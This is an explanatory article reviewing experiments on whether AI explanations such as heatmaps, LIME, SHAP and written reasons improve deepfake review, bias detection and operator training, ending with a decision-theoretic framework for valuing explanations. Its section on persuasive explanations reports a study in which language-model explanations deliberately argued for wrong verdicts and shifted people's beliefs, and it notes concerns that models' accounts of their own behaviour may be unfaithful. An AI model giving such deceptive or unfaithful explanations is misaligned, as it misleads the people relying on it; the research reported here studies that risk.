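# Do explanations of AI decisions improve forensic analysis, bias detection and operator training? How usefulness is tested

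## What does it mean to test an explanation by its usefulness?

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is information that comes with a model's output and should help a person understand why the model produced it. Researchers in explainable AI have developed explanations for many kinds of models, in the form of heatmaps, lists of influential inputs and written reasons. Developers add them hoping that people will catch more of a system's mistakes, notice its biases or learn a skill from it. A utility test checks this with an experiment that measures how an explanation changes performance on a stated task.

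For example, a reviewer may have to decide whether a portrait is a photograph of a real person or an AI-generated image. The screen shows the text "AI predicts image to be: Synthetic (Fake)" above the face and a heatmap over it, red around the mouth and one ear and blue elsewhere. The text is AI advice, meaning the model's output (a verdict or a score) without any explanation. The heatmap is the explanation. The reviewer may not know how often the detector is right, but still has to choose between the two answers.

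Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested screens like this on 1,260 online participants. Each person judged 18 faces without help and then 18 more with the verdict, the heatmap or both. People were right about 56% of the time without help, and the heatmap didn't change that, whether it appeared alone or beside the verdict. The verdict alone raised accuracy to 59%, or to 61% when it came from the better of two detectors. These gains were small, and the detectors were right on only about 50% and 60% of the images, so there was not much good advice to explain. Still, people did better with the verdict alone than with the verdict and heatmap together.

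### Forms of explanation

The heatmap in this case is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Highlighted words do the same for text. Boyd and colleagues used class activation maps, which colour the regions where a weighted sum of the activity in the network's last convolutional layer is large. Such a map shows a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer has to guess what to look for. If it colours an ear red, the model could have responded to a blurred edge, a mismatched earring or odd lighting.

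Feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. The most common methods in the experiments are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the face into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the detector's score for each altered copy. LIME then fits a weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and displays the patches with the largest weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for this face among the features. If the face scores 0.90 and the average is 0.50, the shares add up to 0.40. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in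 which the features could become known.

A nearest-example explanation shows the reviewer the faces in the detector's training data that are closest to this one by the detector's own measure, each with its known label. A counterfactual shows a change that would have reversed the output, such as the same face with matching earrings, which the detector would have classed as authentic. *LayLens* (2025), a tool for examining deepfakes (images generated or altered with AI to pass as real), offers something close to a counterfactual. It places the suspect face beside a plausible reconstruction of the original, but that reconstruction would not necessarily reverse a detector's output.

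Language models can also write their reasons in sentences. One sample in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) reads "the face appears to be very smooth and lacks the natural texture". This sentence names the supposed defect, which a heatmap cannot do. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes such written reasons from chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

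### Plausibility, faithfulness and utility

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Utility is whether people do the task better with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness for language systems and called it dangerous to confuse them. Sun treats utility as a further dimension of quality that evaluators have to measure separately.

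Plausibility is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers only have to ask people for their judgment. *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large benchmark of deepfakes with explanations, asked participants to compare explanations in pairs, and they preferred the benchmark's detailed ones to human-written ones 62% of the time. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion* had three computer-vision experts rate the written reasons, but only for images that the detector had classified correctly. This is a fair way to study wording, but it excludes the images the detector got wrong, where a reviewer most needs protection from it. Neither result measures how many fakes a reviewer would catch, and higher ratings do not always come with better performance.

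An explanation can look right and have almost nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing learned remained. They recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal under this test, but maps from Guided Backpropagation still traced the outline of the bird in the picture, much as an edge detector would without any trained model. Grad-CAM, a close relative of the maps that Boyd and colleagues used, did respond to the randomisation, so their disappointing result with faces probably wasn't caused by heatmaps that ignore the model.

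This risk is greater for written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns from human-written rationales to justify the model's output in text. The component learns to sound more like a person, but nothing in its training makes the text reflect the model's computation. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, suspect that training language models on human feedback may also make their accounts of their own behaviour less faithful.

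A perfectly faithful explanation is not guaranteed to help people. As Lundberg and Lee point out, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people such a model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and could follow the whole calculation, while others saw only the same prediction. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at guessing what the model would predict. But two of the twelve test apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these errors less than people who could not. The researchers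 suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd floor plans, and when they added a line of text pointing them out, the difference nearly disappeared.

An explanation can look wrong and still be useful, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky. For one husky that the model labelled a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, which is why the explanation helps people see that the model is bad. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the model before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice, since no comparison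 group did so without explanations. The experiment also tested only how the students judged the model, not whether they became better at telling wolves from huskies.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued the visible defects of generated faces and found mismatched earrings in more than half of the earring-wearing faces from StyleGAN2, a widely studied generator. A heatmap that always coloured the ears red, whichever parts of the image the detector had used, might therefore help people review those images, but it would mislead anyone trying to repair the detector.

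### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the usual starting point for testing explanations on tasks. It criticizes much of the field for relying on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it", and proposes sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For the face detector, the users would be forensic examiners working on the kind of images they meet in casework. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often lay participants, but simplifies the task. Participants might judge single faces online, predict the detector's verdict from its explanation, or state what would have to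 change in the image to reverse the verdict. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a program instead of people to score the explanation on some formal property, such as how few patches it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of explanation.

These levels describe an experiment's setting and do not correspond exactly to plausibility, faithfulness and utility. For example, asking people which of two explanations is better is human-grounded evaluation, but it measures plausibility. Most of the evidence is human-grounded. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which used novices. The face experiment of Boyd and colleagues also used novices.

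Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations at the application-grounded level, with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in service. They argued that properties such as fidelity (their word for faithfulness) are little guide to how much an explanation helps in a given job. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and then with both the score and an explanation. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations from LIME, SHAP and a third method recovered part of the lost accuracy. Whether the explanations helped therefore depends on the comparison, since they improved accuracy over the score alone but not over the data alone.

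### What each use requires

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave examples of what an explanation might improve, such as identifying errors, "less discrimination" and, for a system that gives homework hints, the student's score on a later test. These correspond closely to the main uses of explanations in forensic analysis, bias detection and operator training, and each needs its own measurement.

In forensic review, the outcome is the accuracy of the final decision, counted separately for the fakes that reviewers catch and the genuine images that they clear. In face comparison, where the question is whether two photographs show the same person, the corresponding error is a false match. Explanations have far more room to improve accuracy on images from StyleGAN2 than on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues found that 524 people working without help were about 57% accurate on single images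 from StyleGAN2, 75–82% accurate on images from OpenAI's GPT-5 and close to 90% accurate on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Images from the newer generators were easier to spot, apparently because their faces look too polished.

Bias detection concerns the model's behaviour over many cases. Demographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs or errors between groups defined by traits such as sex, ethnicity or age. Suppose the face detector wrongly flags genuine photographs of older people twice as often as those of younger people. No single heatmap would reveal that. The bias may also arise through a proxy feature, an input that is not a protected trait but is correlated with one, as a postcode can be with ethnicity. Because people can notice a bias without correcting it, an experiment has to measure separately whether they notice it and whether their own final decisions treat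 the groups more equally. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw bias detection as one of the better arguments for having explanations, because nobody can list in advance every form of discrimination to check for.

A test of explanations used for training should measure how well people do the task afterwards, without the AI or its explanations. Accuracy during practice with the AI is not a good measure, because a trainee can score well by copying the AI's answers. Guo and colleagues tested people without AI help, although their lessons came from a human-made catalogue of defects and not from a model's explanations. Participants judged one set of faces, took a short course and then judged new faces. With lessons specific to StyleGAN3, accuracy on single images rose from 65% to 79%. Five months later, 342 of the participants came back, and their accuracy had not declined significantly. Everyone received some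 form of training, so practice with the test itself may have contributed to the gain.

### Following advice and rejecting it

When the AI remains available, an explanation works largely by changing when people follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis separate trust, an attitude towards the system, from reliance, which is what a person does with its advice. For example, a reviewer with a long queue may follow a detector she does not trust. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance is rejecting advice when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

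| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overall accuracy cannot distinguish between these cells. Suppose a detector is right on 80 faces out of 100. A reviewer who follows every verdict gets 80 right and accepts all 20 of the detector's errors. A second reviewer who follows 70 of the 80 correct verdicts and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones also gets 80 right. Only the second reviewer can tell good advice from bad to any degree, but an explanation that made the first reviewer perform like the second would not change overall accuracy.

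*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of breakdown in an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, and seeing the assessments made people no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. Boyd and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect with faces. People agreed with the detector more when its verdict came with a heatmap than when it came alone, and because the detector was so often wrong, they did worse.

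## Why is it not enough to ask users whether an explanation is good?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. Researchers usually use questionnaires that ask participants to rate, on a five- or seven-point scale, how far they trust the AI, understand it or find it helpful. Some researchers show two explanations side by side and ask which is better. Such ratings could replace a test of usefulness if people knew which explanations improve their decisions, but a few experiments have measured both ratings and performance on the same task, and the two do not reliably agree.

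### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Each recommendation came with an explanation, which was either four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one case the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could discover this by comparing the plate with the four photographs.

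Of the 102 participants, 18 worked without the AI and got 46% of the plates right. Another 19 saw only the AI's advice and got 68% right. The remaining 65 also saw explanations, with each type used on twelve plates, and got 74% right. They rated the AI as more helpful than the advice-only group did, so ratings and performance both favored giving some explanation over none.

Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%), trusted the AI more with them (65%) and found it more helpful with them (68%). When the recommendation was right, accuracy was about the same with either type of explanation. When it was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the lists. A developer who relied on these ratings would have picked the explanation that caused more over-reliance. The type of explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy,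 because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates, but catching those errors is the main reason to have a person check the AI. The researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

### Predicting the AI's answer

Many researchers ask people to predict a model's output instead of asking for their opinion of the explanation. Each prediction is right or wrong, and good predictions show that people have learned something from the explanation about how the model behaves.

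Buçinca and colleagues also tried this, with 183 participants, the same plates and the same two types of explanation. This time the screen also stated the true fat content, and participants had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type. When the explanation contained a mistake, they were right 40% of the time with the photographs and 41% with the lists. These scores gave no reason to expect a 15-point difference in the real task. The preferences were misleading because they reversed, with 62% saying they would rather use the AI with the photographs if they had to assess the fat content of food.

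The researchers attribute the reversal to effort. People cannot predict the AI's answer without studying its explanation, but someone judging a plate can look at the food, glance at the recommendation and skip the rest. Participants in the prediction task found the lists slightly more demanding than the photographs. The researchers suspect that people doing the real task avoided this work by following the recommendation, and perhaps also took the more demanding explanation as a sign of competence. They did not test this directly, but the results of a small third study are consistent with it. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made participants read them.

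Being able to predict a model's output is different from knowing whether that output is correct. Someone who has learned that a face detector labels every picture with a blurred ear as fake can predict its labels perfectly, but still needs another way to tell whether a given picture is fake. In the apartment-pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple model's coefficients were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. Testing whether people can predict a model's output therefore directly measures what an engineer needs to anticipate its behavior on new inputs, but only indirectly measures what a reviewer needs to decide a case.

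### Usefulness ratings in fact-checking

Fact-checking is closer to forensic work than judging plates of food is. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judge eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the AI's truthfulness rating. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and a third instead saw a short explanation, written by people as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

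The journalists rated both kinds of explanation as more useful than the bare rating, but their accuracy did not depend on which version they used. They were right 88% of the time alone and 89% with the AI. The AI was right only 75% of the time, so its explanations had little room to help people who were already much more accurate. With only eight to ten journalists per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

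Crowdworkers gained more, going from 73% alone to 82% with the AI. They trusted the system more with either kind of explanation, with no significant difference between the two. But their accuracy came close to the journalists' only with the written explanations, and remained significantly behind with the highlights. Judged by trust ratings alone, the two designs would have seemed about equally good.

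Schmitt and colleagues also warn that explanations can lead crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly when it is wrong. Crowdworkers followed the AI on the two mislabelled items much more than journalists did. But this is weak evidence that the explanations caused it, because it compares crowdworkers with journalists rather than people who saw explanations with people who didn't.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful, but they did not consistently improve performance and sometimes produced overconfidence. Both papers give 406 as a participant count, so they may share data, and counting them as two independent results would be unwise.

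### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Researchers can also measure how often people change their minds after reading an explanation. Unlike a rating, this records something people do, but it doesn't show whether the explanation helped, because an explanation can move people toward the right answer or away from it.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how AI feedback affected 589 people's beliefs about news headlines. Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing the AI's feedback. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason. The researchers generated the reasons by giving GPT-3, an early language model, a headline and the opening "This is FALSE because" or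 "This is TRUE because". To get deceptive explanations, they used the wrong opening and selected the most coherent results.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Correct feedback moved people in the right direction, but honest explanations changed ratings less than deceptive ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and part of the difference may arise because people who already lean towards the right answer have further to move when the AI argues for the wrong one.

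Even if the two kinds of explanation were equally persuasive, a system that argues as well for its errors as for its correct answers would still score highly on a test that rewards changing minds. Participants did find explanations less credible when the reason did not logically support the verdict. But a reader can check that link without knowing anything about the subject, and a valid argument from a false premise passes the check. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against being misled.

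*ForgeryGPT* (2024), a language model that detects and explains altered images, was tested in a way that has this problem. Its developers asked five people to judge 100 images, all of them forged, before and after reading the system's explanations. At first they recognised 74% as fake. After reading the explanations, they switched 81% of the images they had taken for real to fake, which would bring the total to about 95%. Explanations that called every image fake would have produced the same kind of result, because the test included no genuine photographs. The system's verdicts were right on only about 73% of images in the collection from which the test images came, so in ordinary use roughly one explanation in four would support the wrong answer. The developers accurately describe the 81% as evidence of "strong persuasive capability".

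### How researchers judge explanations of deepfakes

Most recent work on explaining deepfakes does not ask people to make a decision. In the evaluation of *LayLens*, the tool that puts a suspect image beside a reconstruction of the original, 15 participants looked at ten images, again all manipulated. They preferred its simplified explanations to the technical ones in 65% of cases. After using it, 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future, and 93% were interested in using such a tool. The simplified explanations scored significantly higher on ease and clarity, though not on perceived accuracy. These results are decent evidence that the simplified text is easier to read, but they don't show that anyone became better at spotting deepfakes, and people who became more confident without becoming more skilled would be worse off.

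The human ratings in *XPlainVerse* are informed opinions about style from ten people recruited from research groups at the developers' institutions. The raters favoured the benchmark's detailed explanations for technical users by 74% to 8%, and narrowly favoured a simpler style for general users.

Besides the ratings, *XPlainVerse* has two automatic scores, both running from 0 to 1. For EntityScore, a language model lists the objects or regions that an explanation identifies as suspect, then checks how many also appear in a reference explanation, and the reverse. EvidenceScore does the same for visual cues. General text similarity is not enough, because a model can keep writing the right sort of text after it has become much worse at recognising fakes. One tested model had an F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, of 94% on images from familiar generators but 33% on images from unfamiliar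 ones. The similarity between its explanations and the references fell only from 0.70 to 0.65, while EvidenceScore fell from 0.37 to 0.22.

These scores now decide competitions. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, ranked systems on 200,000 hidden images with the formula

score = ½ D + ½ (0.4 R + 0.6 G)

where D is detection performance, R combines similarity to the reference texts with readability, and G is the average of EntityScore and EvidenceScore. The winning team had slightly worse detection than the runner-up but better explanations. It scored 0.53 for entities and 0.42 for evidence. This looks low until one learns that when five people explained the same ten images for *XPlainVerse*, their agreement with one another was 0.50 and 0.44. The images and references were different, so the comparison is rough, but there may not be a single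 correct explanation for a system to match.

A high G means that an explanation names the same defects as the reference. It does not measure faithfulness, because the detector may not have used those defects to reach its verdict. The winning team, for example, used one set of models for the verdict and another for the explanation. G does not measure utility either, and Narang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the explanations help people verify a verdict.

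*FORGE* (Kundu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) went further than most studies. Three annotators, trained for 90 minutes with a domain expert, rated 300 samples from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, specificity and "forensic helpfulness". "Faithfulness" here means that the text fits the image, not that it reflects how the model reached its output. The helpfulness ratings are annotators' guesses about what would help investigators, who took no part in the study. *FORGE* then calibrated GPT-4o against the ratings and used it to score the remaining samples, which raises the separate question of whether a model can stand in for human judges. *ForenX* (2025), which presents another system for explaining generated images, also used a language model to grade explanations against reference texts.

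The most informative measure in *FORGE* is how often an explanation flagged a region that nobody had manipulated, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. On altered faces this happened in 13% of explanations, against 29% for a version without the system's second image encoder and 64% for the original model without forensic training. A low rate is useful because an explanation that points at the wrong part of a face will probably mislead a careful investigator. But the rate does not show whether the investigator reads the explanation, or what happens when the verdict is wrong. In 2022, Boyd and colleagues had counted how many fake and genuine images people judged correctly with and without explanations, but none of these evaluations did so.

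### What ratings are good for

Buçinca and colleagues did much to discredit ratings as a substitute for measuring performance, but they still recommend them as a complement. Trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to a system at all, and an explanation cannot help people who ignore it. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on food choices in which restricting access to the AI's recommendations made people think for themselves and reduced over-reliance. Participants found this more demanding, which could put them off using such a system outside the laboratory. A utility test with paid participants would miss that problem because they have to use the system they are given.

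Ratings are also useful for finding explanations that people cannot understand. People can reliably tell when they are confused, even if they are poor judges of whether an explanation has improved their decisions. If most readers are baffled by a technical account of shadow discrepancies and resolution artefacts, a developer does not need a large experiment to know that it needs rewriting.

The remaining argument for relying on users' ratings is cost. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks take time and money and could slow the field down. Their figures suggest that the expense is modest with lay participants. They recruited 200 people at $2 each for the prediction task and 113 people at $5 each for the real one, for totals of $400 and $565. Experts are harder to recruit. Schmitt and colleagues needed partner media outlets to find 27 journalists, and forensic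 examiners are presumably no easier to find. A developer with twenty candidate explanations cannot try them all on examiners, so it is reasonable to use ratings to discard the unintelligible ones first. Using ratings to choose the best one is riskier, since in the food experiment that would have eliminated the photographs.

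## How is the value of an explanation defined and calculated?

A utility test compares two scores. For example, reviewers might judge 80% of images correctly with an explanation and 78% without it. The difference could be small because the explanation was poor or because the task left little room for improvement. To distinguish these cases, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) calculate the best anyone could do on the task with the information on the screen, and how much of that information people already use. Their method, described in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. In an earlier version of the paper, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argued that anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation should also name a task it is supposed to improve.

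### The task and the ideal agent

A decision task consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a payoff for each combination of state and action, and the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case (the prior). Suppose a reviewer has to label images as fake or authentic, and 30% of them are fake. The states are "fake" and "authentic", and the actions are giving one label or the other. A correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Anything the reviewer sees before answering, such as the image, the detector's verdict or a heatmap, is a signal. The task also includes how often each signal occurs with each state.

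Guo, Ustun and Hullman then imagine an ideal agent that knows all of these frequencies but does not know whether the image in front of it is fake. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn the signal into a probability for each state, and picks the answer with the highest expected payoff. Its average score with a signal V is

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

where v is a particular value of the signal, a is an action, s is a state and u is the payoff. Without any signal, the agent can only give the same answer every time. Always answering "authentic" is right for 70% of the images, so R(∅) = 0.70.

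Now suppose the agent can see the images. Of every 100, 30 have a visible defect, and 25 of those are fake. Of the 70 without a defect, 5 are fake. The agent answers "fake" when it sees a defect and "authentic" otherwise, so it is right on 25 + 65 = 90 images and scores R(X) = 0.90, where X stands for the image. Its ten errors are the five fakes without a defect and the five authentic images with one. Nobody who has only this information can do better on average.

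### The three values

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from examining the individual images:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

The formula for the "theoretic value of explanation" does not include an explanation, so the result is the same for a heatmap as for a written reason. Hullman therefore treats this value as a property of the task in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*. She advises against testing explanations on a task where the value is small, because even perfect use of the information would barely help.

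The human-complementary value takes account of what people already know. Suppose the reviewers first judge 100 images without help and mark each as certainly fake, probably fake or authentic. The ideal agent then sees their answers but not the images.

| Reviewers' answer | Fake images | Authentic images | Ideal agent's answer | Agent's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fake | 16 | 6 | Fake | 16 |
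| Probably fake | 4 | 9 | Authentic | 9 |
| Authentic | 10 | 55 | Authentic | 55 |

The reviewers are right on 75 images. The ideal agent gets 80 right, because it knows that these reviewers are usually wrong when they answer "probably fake". So R(A) = 0.80, where A stands for people's own decisions, and

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

The five images between 75 and 80 do not count towards this value, since people could get them right by acting less on weak suspicions, without finding anything new in the images. The 0.10 measures information that is in the images but not in people's answers.

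Some of that information may be in the explanation itself. To measure this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the ideal agent people's decisions and the explanation Z, and calculate R(A, Z) − R(A), which they call the independent part. The remainder, R(X) − R(A, Z), is the contextual part, which people can gain only if the explanation helps them get more out of the image. In a chest X-ray example, the images were worth about 0.12 more than the radiologists' reports, but explanations from LIME, SHAP and similar cases contained little of this extra value on their own.

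The behavioural value is the average change in people's score caused by giving them the explanation. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to see the AI advice with the explanation or the AI advice alone. (The group that sees only the advice is the advice-only arm.) If people score 0.78 with the advice and 0.80 with the explanation as well, then

behavioural value = 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02

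This explanation adds two correct answers per hundred images, which is a tenth of the theoretic value and a fifth of the human-complementary value. People who see it still score 0.10 below the ideal, so the images contain useful information that they are not using. The developer therefore has good reason to redesign the explanation or train people to use it. If the ideal agent could score only 0.81, the same gain of 0.02 would be two-thirds of the possible improvement for people who start at 0.78, and improving the explanation further would have little benefit.

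The behavioural value can also be negative, or larger than the theoretic value. It is larger when people without the explanation score much worse than they would by giving the same answer every time. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because simply telling people the prior could have improved their scores.

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and human-complementary values before showing anyone the explanation. The calculations require only a set of cases with known answers and a sample of people's decisions on them. If either value is close to zero, the developer can skip the experiment or choose a better task.

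### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from most explanations

Most explanation methods compute the explanation from the model's inputs and output. In symbols, Z = E(X, Ŷ), where Ŷ is the output and E is the method. Proposition 1 of the paper is that such an explanation cannot raise the score of an ideal agent that already has the inputs and the output:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

For a given image and verdict, the method can produce only one explanation, which the ideal agent could work out for itself. Seeing the explanation therefore doesn't change the probability that the image is fake, p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ), so the agent picks the same answer and gets the same payoff. Guo, Ustun and Hullman derive this from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more useful for any decision. The detector's verdict is also redundant for the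 ideal agent, because the detector computes it from the image.

Such an explanation can therefore help only where people fall short of the ideal agent. A reviewer may overlook a mismatched earring that a heatmap would have highlighted. Another may notice every clue but combine them badly, and could use the heatmap to check whether the detector relied on something sensible. Someone who does not know how fake and genuine images differ cannot make that check, because they cannot tell whether a highlighted ear is a good reason for the verdict. They would need more direct information, such as the probability that the verdict is correct.

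Extra information can also make decisions worse if people count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who treat AI advice as independent evidence even though it rests partly on clues they have already seen. In the model, the advice helps only if its new information outweighs their errors in using it. The model covers advice, not explanations, but a heatmap could cause the same problem. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30% probability that a photograph is fake, and a blurred ear is twice as common in fakes as in genuine photographs. Noticing a blurred ear raises the probability to 46%, so "authentic" is still the better answer. If a heatmap then highlights the ear and the reviewer counts it as a second, separate clue, the estimate rises to 63% and the reviewer switches to "fake".

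### When Proposition 1 does not apply

Proposition 1 assumes that the person can see everything the model used. But a detector may analyse the full-resolution file and its metadata while the reviewer sees only a smaller copy. A heatmap or a written reason can then provide information the reviewer lacks, and even an ideal agent in the reviewer's position could gain from it. An explanation that draws on something outside the model's inputs, such as a search for the original photograph, can also contain new information.

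The result depends just as much on the ideal agent's knowledge of the frequencies. The agent already knows how often images like the one under review are fake, so it learns nothing from the labelled images in a nearest-example explanation. A perfectly rational newcomer lacks that knowledge and could gain it from the examples.

People may also have information that is not in the model's inputs. A reviewer might recognise the person in a photograph or know who sent it, and could then score higher than an ideal agent that has only those inputs. To check for this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the ideal agent people's decisions as well as the inputs. If its score rises, the decisions must contain private information, and the higher score becomes the new ceiling.

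### Testing the values on two experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to an audit of a language model and also reanalysed two earlier experiments with people. One came from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), in which people were asked to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid crowdworkers wrote the deceptive ones. The AI was a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. In each version of the experiment, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

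| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews with known labels | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The other experiment comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The reanalysis covers the part where people judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. About 100 people in each group judged 50 reviews. People working alone in pilot studies were right 87% of the time on beer and 85% on books, and the AI was right 84% of the time on both. The explanations highlighted words that supported the AI's answer ("top-1"), highlighted words for both answers ("top-2"), or switched between these two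 approaches depending on the AI's confidence ("adaptive"). In another version ("expert"), one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight.

The behavioural values in the reanalysis, as changes in the share of correct answers, were as follows.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
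| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Top-1 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Top-2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Top-1 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Top-2 | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
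| Beer reviews | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

### The random heatmap

For the hotel reviews, the comparison group must be the one that saw only the AI's verdict. That group's accuracy was 61.9%, and the gains of 0.10 and 0.08 are close to how much higher accuracy was with a heatmap or similar reviews. Compared with people who had no help, the heatmap group would have gained 0.21, but about half of that came from the verdict.

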